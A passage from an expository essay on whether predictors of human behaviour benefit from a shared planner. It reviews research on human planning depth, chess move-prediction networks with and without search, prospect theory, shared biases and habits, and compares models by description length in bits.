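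A model that considered every sequence to the end, up to 256 of them, matched 77 percent of choices. Huys and colleagues then gave each person one probability of abandoning a branch right after a large loss and another of abandoning it at any other step. Most people were more likely to stop after a large loss, even when stopping cost them money. The model matched 91 percent of choices once it also included an attraction to places that had paid well in the past, which resembles habit more than planning.

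Both percentages come from the same choices used to fit the model, so they overstate how well it would predict new ones. The extra settings still seem worth storing, by a rough estimate. If each volunteer made about 120 choices and errors were equally likely on every choice, raising the accuracy from 77 to 91 percent would save about 41 bits per person, while the four settings that the full model adds to complete look-ahead take about 14 bits. The rule "stop at a large loss" belongs in the shared planner because most people followed it, and only its strength needs to be stored in the bias data.

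The same study shows how closely a limit on search can resemble a preference. If a person stops with probability g at each step, the model's average value for an action is approximately

immediate reward + (1 − g) × value of the best next action

The same formula also describes someone who searches to the end but cares less about later rewards. Alice could store g as bias data or as goal data using the same number of bits.

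### One depth does not fit every problem

A fixed planning depth for each person is too simple. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans in a gem-collecting task with planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, the planner that best explained people's choices was the shallowest one that could solve those problems. A predictor that stored "depth three" for someone would therefore be wrong on both easy and hard problems.

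In 12.5 million online games, chess players also spent more time on positions where a chess program gained more from a deep search, and stronger players did so to a greater extent. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports this finding, which Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) review in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*.

One way to predict such adjustments is to store how much a person minds the effort of thinking instead of how far ahead they think. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe models in which a person considers another possibility only if doing so is likely to improve the final choice enough to justify the effort. Experimenters have tested this idea by hiding the rewards on a small map and making volunteers click to uncover each one, with a three-second wait, so that the order of the clicks reveals the search.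 Volunteers tended to follow one path to its end before looking at another when the large rewards were at the ends of the paths, but they compared the first steps of several paths when the large rewards were at the start. A model that planned its clicks optimally, with the penalty for each click as its main setting for each person, predicted behavior better than combinations of simpler search rules in seven of eight environments.

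This arrangement keeps the bias data very short, since one number can produce a different depth for every problem. But it makes the shared planner longer and much slower, because the planner must compute what is worth considering before it computes what to do.

### What the scores contribute when the search is short

When a person stops searching early, their action depends on how they score the positions they have reached. Looking one step ahead would be enough with perfect scores, but without any scores the search would have to reach the goal. The less a person searches, the more a prediction of their actions depends on an accurate description of how they score positions, which may be long.

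In the town with 1,000 road segments, scoring every combination of segment and destination would take a million entries, a third as many as the full table of turns, so a planner that relied on these scores would lose most of its advantage. A rule such as straight-line distance replaces the table of scores with one line, if people's sense of which places are promising follows a similar rule. In four-in-a-row it seems to, since five pattern weights were enough for useful predictions. In the chess experiment, the scores came from a neural network, and the search and fitted budgets together added only 2.1 points to its accuracy.

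Even in four-in-a-row, the search model misses regularities that are easy to state. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained networks on the game to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that comparing such networks with the search model has led to additions to the model, including a simple bias in opening moves. A predictor can store this bias without any search.

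People new to a game may barely search. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 board games, almost all of them unfamiliar, to 238 people and asked how likely each player was to win, before anybody had played. The model that fitted best looks only one move ahead. It is more likely to choose moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's, and it simulates about six games against itself. Its estimates accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average judgments, about as much as the noise in those judgments allowed. A model that looked about five moves ahead and scored positions in a more refined way accounted for 65 percent. These results concern judgments about games, but Collins and colleagues report that the same model also generally captures how first-time players move.

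The result weakens the case for search more than the case for a shared planner. Looking one move ahead hardly counts as search, and a predictor that doesn't search could learn just as easily to extend its own lines and block the opponent's. But the model computes its scores from each game's rules, so the same procedure works for all 121 games. A system trained to predict beginners could therefore learn something it can reuse across goals without learning to look several steps ahead.

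### Short searches and fixed layers

A short search also fits more easily into a neural network. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each prediction. Each step of an anytime search needs the result of the previous step, so if one step takes three layers, a network of 60 layers has room for at most 20 steps. Vendrov's objection about computation is therefore strong against a planner that follows a long route to its end, but much weaker against one that looks two junctions ahead.

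Short searches also take less storage. In the usual design, every layer has its own weights, so a network that runs the same search step five times must store it five times, whereas the formula for the planner code counted the procedure only once. Five copies still take little space if the step is simple, but a long search could lose much of its compactness.

Gradient descent might also find a short search more easily, because an anytime search gives a usable answer after every step. A network that had learned only the first step could already predict the people who look one step ahead, and learning a second step would improve its predictions of others. This would ease Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a partly learned planner may predict no better than no planner at all. The individual settings would fit into the same structure, since the network would have an answer available after each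 group of layers, and a person's budget distribution would determine how much weight each answer gets.

Even a shallow search can be large. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead means comparing 900 sequences, and looking four ahead means 810,000. A network could examine many positions side by side, but not an unlimited number. People keep the search small by following only promising lines, but then each round of search depends on the results of the last. The four-in-a-row model may need many rounds to produce a plan five moves deep, and those rounds may not fit into the network's layers even though five steps would. A network that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, like those Finzi and colleagues trained, has room for more rounds.

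Searches of intermediate length, such as the four to six moves estimated for four-in-a-row, are the best case for a learned planner, provided that a short rule can also reproduce how people score the positions where they stop. A search of one or two steps fits easily into a network, but the planner offers little compression there because a predictor without search can copy the results by learning how people respond to what is directly in front of them. A long search would offer more compression, but it is harder to fit into the network's layers, and people seldom carry one out.

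## Whether search helps to predict human chess moves

Chess allows a much larger test than four-in-a-row. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, which records every move and gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Strong chess planners, called engines, already exist. An engine searches for the move most likely to win, and programmers can weaken it by limiting how far ahead it looks. If weak players want to win but see only a few moves ahead, a weakened engine should predict their moves well.

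The usual test is *move matching*. A model receives a position from a real game and predicts the player's move. Its move-matching accuracy is the percentage of positions in which it predicts correctly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating is 1525, so these were mostly ordinary players. The paper left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when people may play almost at random.

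### Engines that look less far ahead

Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves when limited to searching 1 to 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. A five-move search did worse than a one-move search, and the 15-move search did best. This was true at almost every rating, so the version of Stockfish that best predicted a weak player's moves would easily have beaten that player. Storing a separate search depth for each rating band would have barely improved the predictions.

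McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gets stronger in ways that have little to do with how people get stronger. A likely reason is that a depth limit causes different mistakes from the ones people make. An engine limited to five moves finds a trap four moves deep however well hidden it is, but can miss one six moves deep that any club player would recognize.

They also tested Leela, an engine that learns to evaluate positions by playing against itself. They weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training, which changes how well it evaluates positions rather than how far it searches. The best version matched 46 percent of human moves. A version from the middle of training matched about 40 percent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so weakening the engine this way did not imitate weaker players either.

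McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with Leela's type of network but trained it on human games to predict the next move. They trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia predicts a move by running the network once, without search. The best networks correctly predicted more than 52 percent of moves, and each network did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. Even the worst pairing, a network trained on 1900-rated players and tested on 1100-rated ones, reached 46 percent, as high as Leela's best result. Maia also predicted players' serious mistakes more often than Leela did.

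The researchers then gave Maia a small search of ten *rollouts*. Each rollout follows one line of play and evaluates the position at its end. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rollouts made no further difference. This suggested that search makes predictions of human moves worse, even when the network evaluating positions was trained on human play.

### Keeping the search close to human play

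Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, an earlier paper than the one on search budgets, got the opposite result with the same Maia networks. Their search chooses which move to explore next by taking the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, and τ(a) is the probability the human-trained network gives that move. The number n(a) counts how many times the search has tried move a, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The larger the constant c, the more the search favors moves that people are likely to play over moves with high evaluations.

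The share of tries that each move receives becomes its predicted probability, π(a). For this kind of search, the resulting policy approximately maximizes

sum over moves of π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(τ ‖ π)

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two policies are. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits that Alice would need to record moves drawn from τ with a code designed for π. The first term rewards good moves, the second penalizes distance from human play, and λ, which is proportional to c, sets the balance between them.

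Suppose the human-trained network gives a natural recapture a probability of 70 percent and a quiet retreat 30 percent, but the retreat scores 0.2 higher on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a search of the size that Jacob and colleagues used, λ is about c/7. With c = 10, the formula gives the recapture a probability of 67 percent. This falls to 53 percent with c = 2 and to 22 percent with c = 0.5, where the search predicts the retreat instead.

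The table below gives their move-matching accuracies, in percent, for a search of 50 rollouts. The Go network was trained on professional games and tested on later ones.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
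| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With the best setting, search added 0.2 points for the weakest chess players, 1.1 for the strongest and 0.7 for the Go professionals. The standard errors are about 0.1 or less, so the larger gains are real. Search also helped more when people had longer to think. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 (give or take about half a point) in the slowest games. Both patterns are consistent with these players searching, and the fitted search budgets also rose with skill and thinking time.

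Accuracy counts only a model's first choice, but the length of Alice's message depends on *log-loss*, the average number of bits needed to record a move. In Jacob and colleagues' results, converted from natural logarithms, search lowers log-loss from 2.08 to 2.05 bits per move for chess players rated 1900 and from 2.00 to 1.96 for Go professionals. In chess, that saves only about one bit across all of a player's moves in a typical game. Still, if the search program took 100,000 bits, saving 0.03 bits per move would offset its length after about three million moves, or roughly 40,000 games.

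### Why the two results conflict

These experiments differ in which moves the program searches, whose evaluations it uses, and how strongly human play constrains its prediction. Stockfish considers any legal move and scores positions by how good they are for a player who will continue to play well. Its prediction is the best move it finds, whether or not a person would think of it. Leela starts from moves it learned to favor by playing against itself, which resemble human moves somewhat more.

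Maia with ten rollouts is harder to explain, because its networks and evaluations came from human games, as they did for Jacob and colleagues. The most likely cause is that c was too small, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do not report its value. In the table, accuracy for players rated 1100 was almost four points lower with the smallest c than with no search. That is less than Maia's drop of 5 to 10 points, so something else probably contributed. Jacob and colleagues point out that programs assign different values to moves they haven't tried yet, and that this choice can matter even in a large search. A search of ten rollouts leaves most of the 30 or so legal moves untried.

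The search that improves predictions makes small corrections to a large network that already predicts most of the moves. When the search relies more on its own calculations than on the network, the predictions get worse. The network accounts for nearly all of the combined description length, and the planner that does the search adds little.

### Better networks without search

Later models reduced even this advantage. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a network with 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie predicts the next move, how long the person will think, and who will win. Its search runs more rollouts where it predicts the person will think longer, with an average of 50 per move.

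Allie matched 55.7 percent of human moves without search and 55.9 percent when it adjusted the amount of search to the predicted thinking time. A fixed search of 50 rollouts also reached 55.9 percent, so the adjustment did not improve overall accuracy. The benefit appeared only among players rated about 2300 and above.

Search made a much larger difference to how well Allie played. In 7,483 games that Zhang and colleagues ran against people on Lichess, the average gap between Allie's playing strength and its opponents' was 127 rating points without search, 80 with a fixed search and 49 with the adaptive search. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie played at a level of about 2140 without search and 2530 with the adaptive version. Search can improve play this much while adding only 0.2 points to prediction accuracy because one bad mistake can lose a game but counts as only one wrong prediction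 among dozens. An average over all moves can therefore hide a few positions where calculation is important.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced Maia-3, a group of networks designed around the 64 squares of the board, in *Chessformer* (May 2026). They tested it on the same 884,049 positions used to test Allie.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nine networks | 92 million in total | No | 51.6 |
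| Maia-2, one network | 23 million | No | 52.0 |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7 |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9 |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4 |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | No | 56.6 |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1 |

The large Maia-3 beat Allie with search by 1.2 points at predicting human moves, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Its advantage over Allie without search was greatest for very strong players, at up to five points. Search had helped Allie predict these same players, so it was probably making up in part for a weaker network. Maia-3 also learned from more recent games, which may account for some of its advantage.

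The first two rows show how much smaller a search-free predictor can be when it stores common knowledge once. The original Maia used nine separate networks, one for each rating band, although any two that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared chose the same move in at least 65 percent of positions. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' ratings as input, and it was slightly more accurate with a quarter of the parameters. Maia-3 uses ratings too. Stating a rating to the nearest 100 points takes fewer than five bits, so each person adds very little bias data.

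Monroe and colleagues report a log-loss for the small Maia-3 that converts to 2.00 bits per move, which is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves. Dennett's rough figure for predicting chess moves from the player's goal implies slightly less uncertainty, 1.6 bits.

The same paper allows a rough comparison between adding search and using a larger network. An even smaller version of Maia-3, with 3 million parameters, needed 2.05 bits per move. The extra two million parameters in the 5-million version save about 0.05 bits per move but take about 31 million bits to store at 16 bits each, so the savings exceed the storage only after some 670 million moves. The search that Jacob and colleagues used saved 0.03 bits per move and needed perhaps a few million moves to save more bits than it took to store. These figures come from different networks and different players, and a compressed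 network would take less space. Still, search seems to need much less storage for the bits it saves, as the compression argument predicts. Its disadvantage is the one Vendrov described, since each prediction requires about 50 runs of the network instead of one.

Recent moves also improve predictions. The original Maia gained about three points when the input included the previous 12 moves. The small Maia-3 scored 54.0 percent given only the current position and 55.4 percent given the seven positions before it as well. Extending the history to 31 earlier positions did not help further. A perfect planner would have almost no use for this information because, apart from a few special rules, the current position determines which moves are good. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal something about the player, such as a plan in progress or a weakness, and they found the largest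 benefit among low-rated players. Alice doesn't need to send any extra data for this, because Bob has already decoded the earlier moves. The predictor can infer part of a person's bias data from them instead of storing it.

Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy at lower ratings has nearly reached its limit, at around 50 percent. Weak players are unsophisticated but inconsistent, and a larger network improved predictions of their moves much less than predictions of experts' moves. If the remaining prediction errors come mostly from players' random slips, no search will remove them.

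"Without search" here means only that no separate program explores continuations. A network might still look ahead within its layers, and Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks does. Maia-3's results therefore make it doubtful that predicting ordinary players' moves requires an added search, but they don't show whether the network learned to plan on its own.

### Search for the strongest players

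Search still improves Maia-3's predictions for the very strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) left the medium-sized Maia-3 unchanged and had Stockfish search the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities. A small additional network then learned how far to adjust each move's probability based on Stockfish's scores.

To isolate the effect of the search, Carlson trained two copies of this additional network on the same games and withheld Stockfish's scores from one. The scores reduced log-loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent for players rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 percent above 3000. The copy without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so extra training on strong players explains little of the gain. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave almost the same results below 3000 and a smaller gain above 3000.

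The improvement was largest, at 41 percent, in positions where Maia-3's top move failed to a tactical reply and the player had avoided it, which is where a player's own calculation should matter most. The improvement also shows that the evaluations need not come from human games, because the additional network can learn how much strong players' moves depend on them, a correction that Stockfish alone lacks.

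Strong engines also play on Lichess, and any left in the data would make Stockfish look like a better predictor of people than it is. Carlson excluded accounts that Lichess had labeled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules, which had supplied more than three quarters of the moves in the data for players above 3000. A parallel test in Go suggests that any remaining engine accounts are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Adding search reduced log-loss by 1.8 percent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2 percent for games from 2025. The difference between these figures is not statistically significant. For strong amateurs, search made practically no difference.

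Carlson did not use search for chess players rated below 2500, who make up almost all players. For them, the best evidence is still that Jacob and colleagues found a gain of about one point or less with older networks, and that search did not improve Allie below about 2300. A system that learns to predict ordinary chess players would therefore gain little from building a search, though one that predicts grandmasters might gain more.

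### Everybody wants to checkmate

Nearly everyone in these games is trying to win, so chess does not test how well one planner serves many different goals, which is where a shared planner should help most. No bits are needed to specify each player's goal, and a predictor can build the goal of winning into its weights. This makes chess an easy case for a predictor that does not search. Similarly, if every driver in a city worked at the same office, a single table listing the turn to take at each intersection could replace the route finder.

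If some players were instead trying to lose all their pieces, a planner that accepted any goal could take the new one as input and use the same search. Maia-3 would need new training, because its predictions depend on what players usually want. The searches in these experiments would also have trouble, because their evaluations come from networks trained to predict wins or from engines built to win, and the human policy that keeps the search realistic comes from players who want to win. Only the procedure for exploring moves, which is the smallest part of the model, would carry over unchanged.

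## Systematic errors that many people share

Some mistakes persist however much a person plans. A driver may think through her whole route and still make the same mistake every day because she gives too little weight to later consequences or believes that a closed road is open. When many drivers share such a mistake, a short formula may be enough to predict it.

### Why a repeated mistake is not noise

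A Boltzmann model cannot represent a mistake that someone makes more often than not. When two options differ in value by Δ, it gives the better one probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ))

where α measures how reliably the person picks better options. This is never less than one half. Suppose a driver wants to get to work quickly but takes the slower of two roads on 90 percent of mornings. If the model has her true goal, the best it can do is set α to zero, and each morning's turn then takes 1 bit to record. A model that gave the mistake its true probability would need 0.47 bits. The Boltzmann model could instead give her a liking for the slower road, but that false goal would lead to wrong predictions on other trips.

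*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) replaced some of this noise with two structured errors, impatience and false beliefs. Its simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The paper models impatience as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is larger for more impatient people.

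Suppose k is 1, and someone values lunch at a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 6. The café is ten steps away, and the shortest route passes a donut shop after eight. At the start, the café counts for 10/11 = 0.91 and the donut for 6/9 = 0.67, so she sets out for the café. Seven steps later, the café counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the donut for 6/2 = 3, so she goes to the donut shop instead. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she did not foresee this change. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee it and might take a twelve-step route that avoids the shop, since the café would still count for 10/13 = 0.77 at the start.

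In one of the paper's examples, a person eats donuts on two trips and reaches the café by the long route on a third. A model without discounting infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise, so its predictions of her next lunch are very uncertain. The model with discounting gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 percent of the 50 volunteers who saw the same trips thought she did. Both figures are close to even, as expected with only three lunches to go on.

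The advantage would grow if she kept to this pattern. A model based only on the fact that she eats donuts two times out of three would need 92 bits to record 100 lunches. A discounting model that was right 95 percent of the time would need 29 bits, plus about four to store k and whether she is naive.

False beliefs can take even less space to record. In another example, somebody walks toward a noodle shop, not knowing it has closed, and ends up at the café. One bit is enough to record whether he thinks the shop is open. If nobody in town has heard that it closed, a single bit can record that belief for everybody.

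### A bias as a small formula

In the program that Evans and colleagues wrote, discounting adds one multiplication to the line that computes value, and a counter for the delay. The same line works for donuts, savings or exercise, so this bias, like the planner, can be reused with any goal.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes choices between gambles in a similarly compact way. In one common version, people replace each payoff x with a subjective value

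v(x) = x^a for gains, and −λ(−x)^a for losses

and each probability p with a weight

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^g)

They then add up w(p) × v(x) over the possible outcomes and tend to choose the gamble with the larger total. If a is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and if λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains. b and g control how much people distort probabilities. Setting all four to 1 gives the ordinary expected value, so prospect theory is a planner for gambles with four adjustable departures from it.

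*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reprints a problem from earlier research about choosing between two machines. Machine A has a 95 percent chance of paying $26 and otherwise takes $1. Machine B has a 95 percent chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. The expected values are $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B, so A is 17 percent better. With a = 0.9, λ = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.65, a 5 percent chance counts as 13 percent and a 95 percent chance as 86.5 percent. The totals become 15.98 for A and 15.58 for B, which reduces A's lead to under 3 percent. With a little random noise, the model predicts that many people will choose B.

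### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

That problem comes from the experiment behind Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They analyzed online workers' choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to learn the best-fitting curves within each type of theory, rather than fitting only formulas theorists had proposed. They then tested the results on problems the networks had not seen.

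| Model | What can affect the value of a gamble | Majority choice predicted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | Subjective payoffs | 81.4 |
| Learned prospect theory | Subjective payoffs and probabilities | 82.3 |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each curve, chosen to suit the problem | 84.2 |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about either gamble | 84.8 |

The learned curves looked much like those that theorists had drawn by hand, and none of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory. Predictions improved most when the model let the contents of one gamble change how people value the other, which prospect theory rules out. Most of this improvement came from the payoffs. Predictions improved markedly when Peterson and colleagues let the value of each payoff depend on all the payoffs in both gambles, but very little when it could depend only on payoffs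 in the same gamble.

Their mixture of theories has two value curves, only one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, only one of which exaggerates small chances. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. The maximum, minimum and variability of the payoffs best predicted which value curve applied. Loss aversion is therefore still a compact module, but the predictor also needs a rule for when to use it.

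Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, measured the same trade-off between size and fit. Their program searched for short formulas that predict choices on about 9,000 of these problems. The table shows some of the formulas it found, with their prediction errors converted to bits.

| Formula | Symbols | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2 | 1.000 |
| Expected value | 10 | 0.932 |
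| Expected utility | 14 | 0.921 |
| Prospect theory | 30 | 0.914 |
| Prospect theory with an uneven comparison | 38 | 0.911 |

Judging from the reported errors, even a model that predicted the exact share of people choosing each gamble would need about 0.86 bits per choice. Expected value alone therefore achieves about half of the possible saving, and prospect theory about 60 percent. This improvement is small, but it saves far more bits than prospect theory's extra complexity adds. If each symbol takes 5 bits, the 20 extra symbols and six extra fitted numbers add about 140 bits, which the better predictions recover after some 8,000 of the dataset's roughly 450,000 choices.

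With less data, a model built on theory can predict better than one that learns everything from scratch. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition in which teams used 210 problems for training and predicted choices on 60 new ones. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th out of 20. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST, a model in which people estimate expected values and also imagine a few possible outcomes. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second. On the much larger dataset, Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST did worse than the unrestricted network.

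### A bias can change with the setting

Some of what the networks learned from online workers does not apply to other people. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on the large online dataset predicted laboratory choices poorly, and networks trained on laboratory choices predicted the online ones poorly. The difference between the datasets was clearest when one gamble had at least as good a chance as the other of paying any given amount or more. On nearly all such problems, 84 to 100 percent of people in the laboratory chose the better gamble, compared with 62 to 97 percent online.

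Thomas and colleagues closed more than half of the gap in prediction error with two numbers. They took a network trained on laboratory data, assumed that 27.6 percent of the online workers were guessing, and made the others' choices less decisive. Adapting a model to another population can therefore take very few bits, at least when the populations differ mostly in noise. The result also suggests that some of the apparent complexity in the online data may come from inattention.

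Which bias applies also depends on how a problem is presented. Hong and colleagues had 2,640 people play a supplier who could send a promotion to one of two customers. One group saw each customer's chance of buying, with and without the promotion. The other group also saw the resulting chances of making no sale, one sale or two. The best formulas for the first group relied mainly on the customers' chances of buying and did not calculate the exact expected payoff. To predict the second group, Hong and colleagues could add a prospect theory term to the first group's formula. Both groups faced the same problems, so a predictor would need information about what was on the screen to apply the right bias.

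How well people reason also varies across two-player games. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 such games. People's ability to choose the best response and to reason about the other player depended strongly on the game's complexity. A neural network again predicted choices better than the leading theories.

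Simple rules of thumb are no more uniform. Seror found a small improvement with a library of simple rules, but it was only about a fifth as large in an earlier dataset with different problems. A rule that is easy to state can still take many bits to apply correctly if the predictor must also store where it holds.

### Positions where many players blunder

Chess can be used to test whether people's mistakes are tied to particular situations or spread evenly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the 18 million test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A network given only the board was right 67.7 percent of the time. Adding information such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and an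 engine's evaluation of the position raised this to 71.7 percent.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then selected positions that had occurred more than ten times and tried to predict whether more than 10 percent of the players who faced each one had blundered. The best network, given only the board, was right 76.9 percent of the time, again on a balanced test. They suggest this task is easier because grouping many players' decisions averages out noise.

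A predictor equally confident in all its answers would save about 0.09 bits per question about a single player and 0.22 bits per question about a group. The gap roughly indicates how much of an individual blunder is chance. The comparison is imperfect because positions that recur come almost entirely from the beginning and end of games. Blunders are also much rarer in ordinary games than in these balanced tests, so the saving per move would be smaller there.

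These results show that the position helps determine whether people go wrong, but not that people choose the same wrong move, which matters just as much for the length of Alice's message. Suppose that 100 players face a position and 40 find the best move. If the other 60 spread themselves evenly over 12 bad moves, recording a player's move takes 3.1 bits on average. If 45 of those 60 instead take the same poisoned pawn and the other 15 spread evenly over three other bad moves, it takes only 1.7 bits, even though the players blunder just as often.

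### Removing scattered errors by majority vote

An experiment with chess networks separates these two kinds of error. A network trained to predict people's moves gives each move a probability, and a setting called the *sampling temperature* controls how it picks a move from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

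Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained three networks, each on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a sampling temperature near zero, the first two networks played at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not outplay the best players in its data.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. In a simplified setting where every player faces the same positions, they prove that a perfect predictor sampling at a temperature of 1 plays like the average of its teachers and so cannot beat the best of them. At low temperature, it plays the most common move. In the example of 100 players, the best move wins by 40 votes to 5 when the errors are scattered, but if 45 players take the poisoned pawn, the predictor makes the same blunder.

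Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with a weak player playing reasonably until making one bad mistake that most others at that level would have avoided in the same position.

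The network trained on players rated up to 1500 may have failed because fewer of their errors were scattered. Its training games contained less variety in the moves people chose from the same position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player does not resemble a noisy 2000 player. If so, much of what separates 1500 from 2000 is a set of mistakes and gaps in knowledge that most 1500 players share, which a predictor could store once for all of them. The scattered errors of weaker players would remain in the residual, as Monroe and colleagues' results also suggest.

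A majority vote across players removes both random mistakes and individual players' lasting quirks, because the more common move outvotes them. A predictor could learn the quirks but not the random mistakes.

### How shared biases change the comparison

If B stands for everything that a predictor stores about shared biases, the planner code now has length

L(P) + L(B) + sum over people of [L(goal) + L(bias)] + residual

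where L(bias) covers only what is particular to one person. Take the planner of 20,000 bits from the earlier example and add 50 shared biases of 200 bits each. The biases take 10,000 bits, and the planner is still two thirds of what everyone shares. But if each bias has a different strength in each of 100 kinds of situation, and each strength takes 10 bits to store, the strengths alone take another 50,000 bits. The planner is then only a quarter of the shared part. The formulas for gambles show the same progression on a small scale, since expected value takes 10 symbols and the best formula with biases takes 38.

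In a city of a million drivers, the 60,000 bits for biases come to 0.06 bits per driver, so the planner's advantage over separate tables hardly changes. Its advantage over a search-free predictor shrinks more. If that predictor's shared part takes 200,000 bits, which already include people's common mistakes, adding the biases to the planner reduces its advantage from 180,000 bits to 120,000. The advantage would disappear if the biases took 180,000 bits to describe.

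A search-free predictor can also be small. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) trained a network called CORE on about seven million choices from 137 psychology experiments, including many on gambles. CORE reads the instructions and the session so far, stores associations in a layered memory, and predicts the next button press. It has about 450,000 parameters and no planning mechanism. On new sessions, it needed 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.79 for a standard network of similar layout and 0.94 for Centaur, a much larger language model trained on human choices.

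Binz and Schulz also estimated the probability of all the training choices after averaging over possible parameter values, which gives a description length that includes the model. The total is about 5.0 million bits for CORE, compared with 6.6 million for the standard network. Recording the choices with CORE's fitted parameters takes 4.4 million bits. The other 0.6 million or so, less than 8 bits for each of the 80,452 sessions, account for the model itself, which describes how people behave across all 137 experiments, including their biases.

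But most of these experiments require little planning. Choosing between two gambles takes one calculation, with no later steps to search. When Binz and Schulz ran CORE as a simulated participant, it reproduced all 11 of the tested effects on exploration but only four of the six on planning. In one of the failures, people had used their knowledge of which choices lead where, and CORE did not reproduce this. Binz and Schulz propose adding a planning mechanism to later versions.

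## Habits and stored responses

A habit is harder to compress than impatience because its content is a particular action in a particular place. One formula for impatience works at every junction, but no general rule predicts which driver will turn left at the church and which will drive past it. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, describe habits as responses that people gradually learn to associate with features of a situation, such as a physical setting or the action they have just performed. The situation then triggers the response without a goal in between. A habit should therefore persist after its outcome has lost its value, and psychologists test for habits by checking whether a response does.

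### Taking away the value of a reward

In an *outcome-devaluation* test, the experimenter trains an action with a reward, makes the reward undesirable, and checks whether the action continues. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic version by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained ones continued. A planner model that included the rats' new aversion to the food would have wrongly predicted that the extensively trained rats would stop too.

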